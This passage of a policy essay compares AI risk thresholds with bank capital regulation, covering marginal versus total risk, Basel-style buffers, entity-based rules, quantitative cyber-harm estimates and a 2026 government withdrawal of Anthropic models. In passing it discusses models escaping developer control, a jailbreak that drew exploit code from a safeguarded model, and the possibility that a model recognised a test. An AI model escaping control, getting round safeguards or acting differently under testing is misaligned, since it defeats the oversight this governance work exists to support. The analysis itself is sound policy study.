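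Aviation regulators can be far more demanding. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites their limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing.

Even good loss records did not settle the minimum capital ratio for banks, because the same losses could have supported anywhere from about 3 to 10 percent. The lack of such a record for AI is therefore a poor reason to have no threshold, though it does justify collecting near misses, such as tests in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

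### Who can enforce the threshold?

American bank supervisors can inspect a bank's books, order it to raise capital and eventually close it. Developers wrote most AI capability thresholds themselves, and Anthropic still calls its policy voluntary. State laws require developers to have frameworks but let them set the threshold levels. Mehta proposes that two bodies in the US Commerce Department receive reports and evaluate models, but concedes that neither can currently demand reports of AI incidents.

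*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) expects Britain to designate major AI providers as critical suppliers to the financial system by the end of 2026, which would bring them partly under financial regulation.

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would fund the body and share its board with independent directors approved by the agency. It could require experts to try to break a model's safeguards before release. Developers might capture such a body, but according to the paper they already lobby in private.

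The body's powers would probably matter more than its board. Swiss supervisors had little power over the big banks and ended up granting them exceptions, and the American Comptroller could not enforce his capital requirement against the Bellaire bank. Both lessons apply to AI with little adjustment.

### When every developer complies

Nearly all AI thresholds are microprudential, meaning they apply to one model or one company at a time. A macroprudential threshold would limit the combined risk from all models. That combined risk can be too high even if every company honestly stays within its own thresholds.

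Suppose each developer promises not to release a model that adds more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the models already available. Five developers then release models in turn, each slightly more useful to an attacker than the last.

| Release | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Added by this model | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
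| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8 points | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.8 points | Yes |
| 3 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.8 points | Yes |
| 4 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.8 points | Yes |
| 5 | 3.2% | 4.0% | 0.8 points | Yes |

Every developer has kept its promise, but the chance of a catastrophe is now four times the increase any one of them was allowed. Another round would bring it to 8 percent. If the developers had compared each model with a world without AI, the second model would already have exceeded the limit, at 1.6 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state it clearly.

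A fixed baseline would not help with every danger. Suppose each of five models independently has a 0.8 percent chance of escaping its developer's control. Each model is within the limit on either baseline, but the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.992⁵, or 3.9 percent.

If the five models instead share a single flaw, the chance that any of them escapes falls back to 0.8 percent, but if one escapes, all five do. With independent flaws, the chance of all five escaping would be about 3 in 100 billion. A threshold applied to one model at a time gives the same result in both cases.

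Shared flaws are plausible because developers use similar methods. Mehta lists possible channels, including training data, cloud providers, test suites and staff who move between companies. Mehta would also see a warning if the same type of jailbreak worked on two developers' models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models many AI agents built on one underlying model and finds that adding more agents never reduces the risk they share.

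Size limits can miss this problem or make it worse. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026), a paper on automated trading, argues that capping the sector's size could increase fragility if the cap pushed firms onto a common platform. It proposes that regulators measure how closely funds' positions or forecast errors move together.

### The case for marginal risk

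Developers still have a point that refusing to give help people can get elsewhere may protect few people. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, accept that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible but doubt that a developer can safely lower its safeguards to match a rival's. The total risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's riskier model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing by using the two together. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, also become more common as more people use poorly protected models.

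Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of someone who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can argue that its own negligence made no difference, because the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every mine liable.

The reasoning is even more dangerous when it includes models that do not exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

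A limit on total risk would avoid this, but someone would have to add up the risks and decide how much of the total each developer could use. No developer has the information or the authority to do that. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution is relatively small. Such an acknowledgment would be a useful warning, but it would not oblige anyone else to act.

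### Three buffers modelled on Basel III

Mehta's scheme is the most detailed attempt to adapt Basel III to AI. It covers models that developers use inside their own companies, which rules for commercial products often miss. Its first measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

Compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1. In Mehta's example, a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it as a research agent. Multiplying the operations by an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15 gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only some of the tools the model can use, so Mehta substitutes the upper estimates of 0.85 and 0.25. The result is then 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the top tier and gives developers a reason to disclose more.

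The next measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The model falls short of the 1,000 weighted hours that the top tier requires. It also scores 0.62 on the Alignment Robustness Score, which measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. The developer must stop the model from writing to software that feeds into its products, freeze its user base and tools, and arrange an independent evaluation. Mehta chose all these thresholds for illustration, and a pilot would have to calibrate them.

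Because banks understated their risk weights, Mehta expects developers to game these measures too. The scheme is based on a recent Basel remedy, which prevents banks from using their own models to cut their risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. Developers would apply standard tables for autonomy and reach, publish the results beside their own estimates, and let outsiders audit them.

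This would limit gaming but not end it. Basel's floor would not have stopped the small bank whose model cut its risk-weighted assets from $58 million to $48.5 million, because the lower figure is still 84 percent of the standard one. Mehta's developer could also reach 1,000 weighted hours by ordering about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, even if the staff learned little. Mehta suggests discounting repeated work, but someone would have to judge what counts as repetition.

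A more basic flaw is that the scheme measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If every developer doubled its models' autonomy, these scores would not change, though growth in compute would still raise the overall measure. American supervisors made the same mistake when they compared banks with their peers while capital fell across the banking industry.

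The scheme also tightens controls when capabilities surge and relaxes them in calmer periods, like Basel's countercyclical buffer. That makes sense for credit because excess debt shrinks as borrowers repay or default, but existing AI models remain as capable as before when progress slows.

Mehta anticipates the objection that the scheme could borrow "the appearance of rigour" from finance without the conditions that make financial ratios work. Mehta therefore proposes testing the measures in exercises before anyone relies on them, which is reasonable as long as a pilot's illustrative numbers do not become rules.

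### Holding money against misalignment

Regulators could borrow more literally from Basel by requiring developers to hold capital against misalignment. The requirement might be 2 percent of revenue for a narrow model whose outputs the developer can formally verify, and 25 percent for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can check. Shareholders would then have a financial reason to prefer safer models.

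A capital requirement might give AI developers the intended incentive, but it would not protect people as it does in banking, where the harm is a loss of money. A developer with $40 billion in revenue from the riskier kind would hold $10 billion, which could compensate the customers of a failed service but would not undo a pandemic.

The percentages would also work like risk weights. If the developer persuaded its supervisor that the model belonged in an 8 percent category, it would free $6.8 billion. Banks understated their risk estimates for smaller gains, and researchers could later check those estimates against default records. A charge on revenue would also miss models that earn none, including those a developer uses only for its own research and those whose weights it gives away.

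### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would decide whom to regulate by the characteristics of the developer, without measuring its models. Their illustrative law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They argue that compute has become a poor guide to danger, since OpenAI's small reasoning models probably fell below the usual thresholds but outperformed many larger models. They also reject dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

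Their model is American financial regulation, which often applies to whole firms because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Rules for a whole AI company could likewise cover its security, staff vetting and internal use of models. They could range from disclosure requirements to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants.

A spending threshold has no risk weights that developers could manipulate to avoid coverage. It would also cover a well-funded start-up that California's revenue condition could miss. A developer might split its spending among several companies, but banking law already has tests for common control, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be conspicuous among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. Some developers might still keep their spending just below $1 billion, as banks kept their assets below $10 billion.

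That kind of bunching would be more worrying in AI. A small bank's failure usually does less damage than a large one's, but a developer that spends $900 million may have a model as dangerous as one from a company that spends twice as much. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. In that case, they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit that they have no very good answer for how governments should regulate the smaller developers.

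## Should an AI threshold be treated as data or as a decision?

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's law, someone would still have to choose a spending threshold of $1 billion rather than $500 million, and a developer just above the line would probably say the number was wrong. If the threshold is data, the developer should be able to prove that with evidence, but if it is a decision, the developer also has to persuade whoever has the authority to choose.

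### The case for data

Most AI thresholds use words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which make predictions hard to prove wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one of several reasons to use numbers instead. If a developer predicts that a model will enable 20 more successful attacks a year and investigators count 200, the developer has to correct its estimate and any threshold derived from it. If it had predicted "no significant increase", it could still argue that the prediction was right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that numbers let people compare AI risks with established threats and see which uncertain inputs matter most.

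Anterola and colleagues have tried to put this into practice. For each way of misusing a model, they calculate:

Expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The calculation adds up the harm that AI contributes across ten types of cyberattack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. It then multiplies the total by 1 if the developer gives the public access through its own servers, or by 2 if it publishes the weights.

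For ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculation assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of damage from each success. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60 percent succeed. The added damage is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The total for all ten types of attack is $67.9 billion.

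All the figures scale with the damage cybercrime would do without AI. The central estimate of that damage is $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Release condition | Added harm, low baseline | Central baseline | High baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
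| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, which they take from California's definition of a catastrophe. The comparison is loose because the law refers to a single incident, while their total consists mostly of many small frauds. But the estimate for public access exceeds $1 billion even with the low baseline, so people who disagree about the baseline can still agree that the threshold is crossed. To bring the total below $1 billion with the central baseline, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release gives them.

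Anterola and colleagues stress that their inputs are weak. They chose most of the values for illustration, and they assume that AI does nothing to help defenders. The 60 percent success rate comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network that succeeded in six of ten attempts. When they instead multiply estimates for each phase of such an attack, they get 8.4 percent.

A more basic problem is that the harm calculation does not produce their proposed threshold. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can sometimes complete the whole simulated attack. Yet by their own figures, a model that never completes it would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, about 50 times the $1 billion benchmark. They instead argue that the first completions mark a real change in ability, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and that a line between no completions and some is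 harder to dispute than one at 5 percent. These are sensible reasons for choosing a line, but they do not show where danger begins.

### Why biology has no number yet

When Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses. But there have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed the full sequence succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there are no records to check their estimates against.

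The available tests also measure the wrong stages. An attacker has to plan the attack, obtain the material, perhaps enhance it, prepare it for use, deliver it and avoid detection. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only three stages, with a 90, 10 and 10 percent chance of success, so that the whole attack has a 0.9 percent chance. A model that makes the first stage certain to succeed raises the overall chance only to 1 percent, while one that raises the second stage to 50 percent raises it to 4.5 percent. Models already score near the maximum on tests of planning, but there are few good tests of the physical stages.

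Anthropic's trials with human participants come closer to measuring the whole process. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on written protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the drop could be noise, and the model might also have recognised the test.

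Anterola and colleagues describe the threshold they would set if they had better evidence. It would apply when a model at least doubled the chance of a successful attack in the 90th percentile of simulations, mainly by helping with the physical stages. Better evidence would show whether a model had done this, but someone would still have to choose the doubling and the 90th percentile.

For automated AI research, they consider modeling the harm infeasible, so they looked for a threshold that the three leading companies had already accepted in effect. They settled on progress at five times the normal pace for at least three months. Three months at that pace yields one extra year of progress, the same as Anthropic's doubling sustained for a year. By their measure, progress up to Mythos Preview ran at 2.7 times the earlier trend. The measurement is fairly precise, but the choice of five is norming,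 since it comes from what the companies had already accepted.

### The case for a decision

A threshold determines how much risk some people may impose on others. A developer's shareholders and customers benefit from a powerful model, but an attack that uses the model may harm people who are neither. Risk modellers can estimate how many victims there will be, but they have no special authority to say how many are acceptable.

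Competent regulators in other industries have set very different limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, cites a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable likelihood ranged from one in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Differences in the activities' benefits may explain some of this 100,000-fold gap. Better accident statistics would not close it, because the two authorities could agree on every statistic and still accept different risks. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

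Koessler and her colleagues identify three judgements behind any such limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and whether it is worse to allow something dangerous or to block something safe. Banking regulators make the third judgement when they weigh missed crises against false alarms.

If setting an AI threshold means making choices about other people's safety, whoever sets it must be accountable, the reasons must be public, and there must be a procedure for changing it. AI developers have done little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one of the developers it graded had asked the public or regulators how much risk they would accept. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours quantitative thresholds but acknowledges that there are no widely agreed criteria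 for when a risk becomes intolerable.

The best objection to the decision view is that if no evidence could show a threshold to be wrong, its author can move it whenever it becomes inconvenient and call the change a new judgement about risk. Holding someone responsible for a decision requires a good deal of data. The Swiss government, for example, had the authority to redefine bank capital and gave reasons for doing so, but outsiders could judge those reasons only by calculating what coverage would have been under the old definition.

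### Deriving one threshold from another

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a way to combine the two views. Society, ideally through regulators, would first set a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the yearly chance of a given amount of damage. Experts would then model how AI could cause that damage and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. Developers would use that level as the capability threshold in everyday decisions, because they can test for capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk.

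Suppose a regulator will accept $1 billion a year in added damage from a model that helps with cyberattacks. Public release would lead to 2,000 extra attempts a year, and each success would cause $5 million of damage. If every attempt succeeded, the damage would be $10 billion, so the highest acceptable success rate is 10 percent. Assume also that a model succeeds as often in real attacks as in tests. The table changes one thing at a time.

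| Change | Highest acceptable success rate | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| Investigators find 4,000 extra attempts | 5% | Empirical |
| Average damage turns out to be $2.5 million | 20% | Empirical |
| The developer vets customers, which cuts attempts by 80% | 50% | The vetting is a choice, its effect is empirical |
| The regulator accepts only $500 million of damage | 5% | Choice |
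| The regulator accepts $2 billion | 20% | Choice |
| The regulator plans for a high estimate of 8,000 attempts | 2.5% | Choice about caution |
| The regulator counts only damage at home, 60% of the total | 17% | Choice about whose losses count |

Deriving the threshold this way moves the choice to an earlier step, which is still an improvement. Legislators can debate whether $1 billion of damage is acceptable, but few could say whether a 10 percent success rate on a simulated attack is. A regulator could also apply the same damage limit to several dangers, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately might allow far more harm from one danger than from another.

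But if a policy states only the final number, readers can't tell how it was reached or how to dispute it. The threshold drops to 5 percent if attacks are twice as common as expected, and also if the regulator becomes half as tolerant. A critic should dispute the first change with incident records, and the second by arguing about what the public should put up with.

When a threshold is calculated from an accepted level of damage, developers can press for lower risk estimates instead of a higher limit. Instead of asking the public to accept $2 billion of damage, a developer that wants a threshold of 20 percent can try to persuade the regulator that the average attack does only $2.5 million of damage, much as banks lowered their risk weights. Koessler and her colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. One remedy they suggest is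 to have separate assessors estimate each step towards the harm, so that nobody estimates the total.

They also think risk estimates are still too unreliable to determine a capability threshold by themselves. A company might keep a threshold that is too lenient according to its own estimates, because the model has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. That is reasonable given the current evidence, but it means the company would still make part of the choice itself.

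### Deciding case by case

A government could instead publish no threshold and judge each model as it appears. The United States came close to this in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected cybersecurity partners. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

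Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

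Some arguments favor discretion of this kind. Nobody can write a threshold in advance for a weakness that researchers discover days after release. Officials may have intelligence they cannot publish, and a developer cannot design a model to sit just below a limit it does not know. Adam Conner, a critic of the policy, accepts in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

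Nobody outside the government could tell whether the action was justified. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action "entirely arbitrary" because officials relied on no formal testing or agreed threshold, and noted that their existing dispute with Anthropic made their motive hard to judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own account of the evidence, but outsiders cannot weigh that account against government reasons they have not seen. When the Comptroller made a demand of the Bellaire bank, a court could at least examine the evidence for it.

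The outcome of the episode did not show other developers where the limit was. According to DW, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. None of these terms sets a limit on how capable a model, or how serious a weakness, can be. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

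An executive order issued ten days before the withdrawal had promised a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security noted that the order cited no statutory authority for one. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy has sued for information about it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

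Case-by-case discretion therefore does badly on both views. It gives critics no measurement to correct and the public no reasons for the decision. Even with a published threshold, the government would still need emergency powers. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute.

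Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. This would give officials and companies a common measure, but someone still has to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model, and the companies whose models might be withdrawn should not decide that alone.

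### What to write into a threshold

The two views lead to different drafting.

| Question | If the threshold is data | If it is a decision |
|---|---|---|
| What should the recorded rationale contain? | The risk model, its inputs and their uncertainty | Who bears the risk, what they gain, and why the author rejected other levels |
| Who may change the threshold? | A technical body with the best evidence | An authority that answers to the public |
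| When? | Whenever an important input changes | At set times, after public notice |
| What happens at a review? | Experts compare predictions with incidents and new tests | The authority reaffirms the level or explains a new one |
| Why have graded consequences? | The risk and its uncertainty are gradual | They let the authority match the burden to the risk it accepts |
| What is a good reason to move it? | An error in an input or a better measurement | A changed judgement about harms, benefits or costs |

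A threshold derived from a risk limit needs both columns. In the example, the rule would list the $1 billion limit, the 2,000 attempts and the $5 million of damage alongside the 10 percent result. A technical body could revise the figures for attempts and damage after publishing its evidence, but only the regulator or the legislature could change the $1 billion limit. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that any trigger for government review needs an authority that can update its criteria as technology changes.

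The rule should also make it harder to loosen the threshold than to tighten it. For example, it could apply a tighter threshold at once but a looser one only to models whose testing has not yet begun. Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for AI research soon after finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. Under such a rule, the company could still have dropped the threshold, but not for that model. The drawback is that a mistaken threshold would sometimes delay a harmless model.

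The same calculation can support graded consequences. In the example, a developer could release a model publicly if its success rate was below 10 percent, offer it only to vetted customers between 10 and 50 percent, and keep it inside the company above 50 percent. Reaching 5 percent could also require the developer to notify the regulator and arrange outside tests. Many industries use a similar system, in which a risk between two limits is acceptable only if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

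The rule must also cover uncertain test results. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if a model succeeds in two of ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. In the example, that range covers every outcome from unrestricted release to no release. More attempts would narrow it, but until then the regulator has to decide whether the developer must show that its model is below the line or someone else must show that it is above. If the burden is on the developer, the model stays inside the company until further tests bring the upper end of the range below 50 percent.

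Nobody can yet fill in the inputs for biological weapons. Whoever sets such a threshold should say openly that it is a judgement and name the evidence that would change it, such as larger trials of the physical stages. They should also set an early date to review the threshold, and it should stay in force after that date unless they publish a reason to change it.
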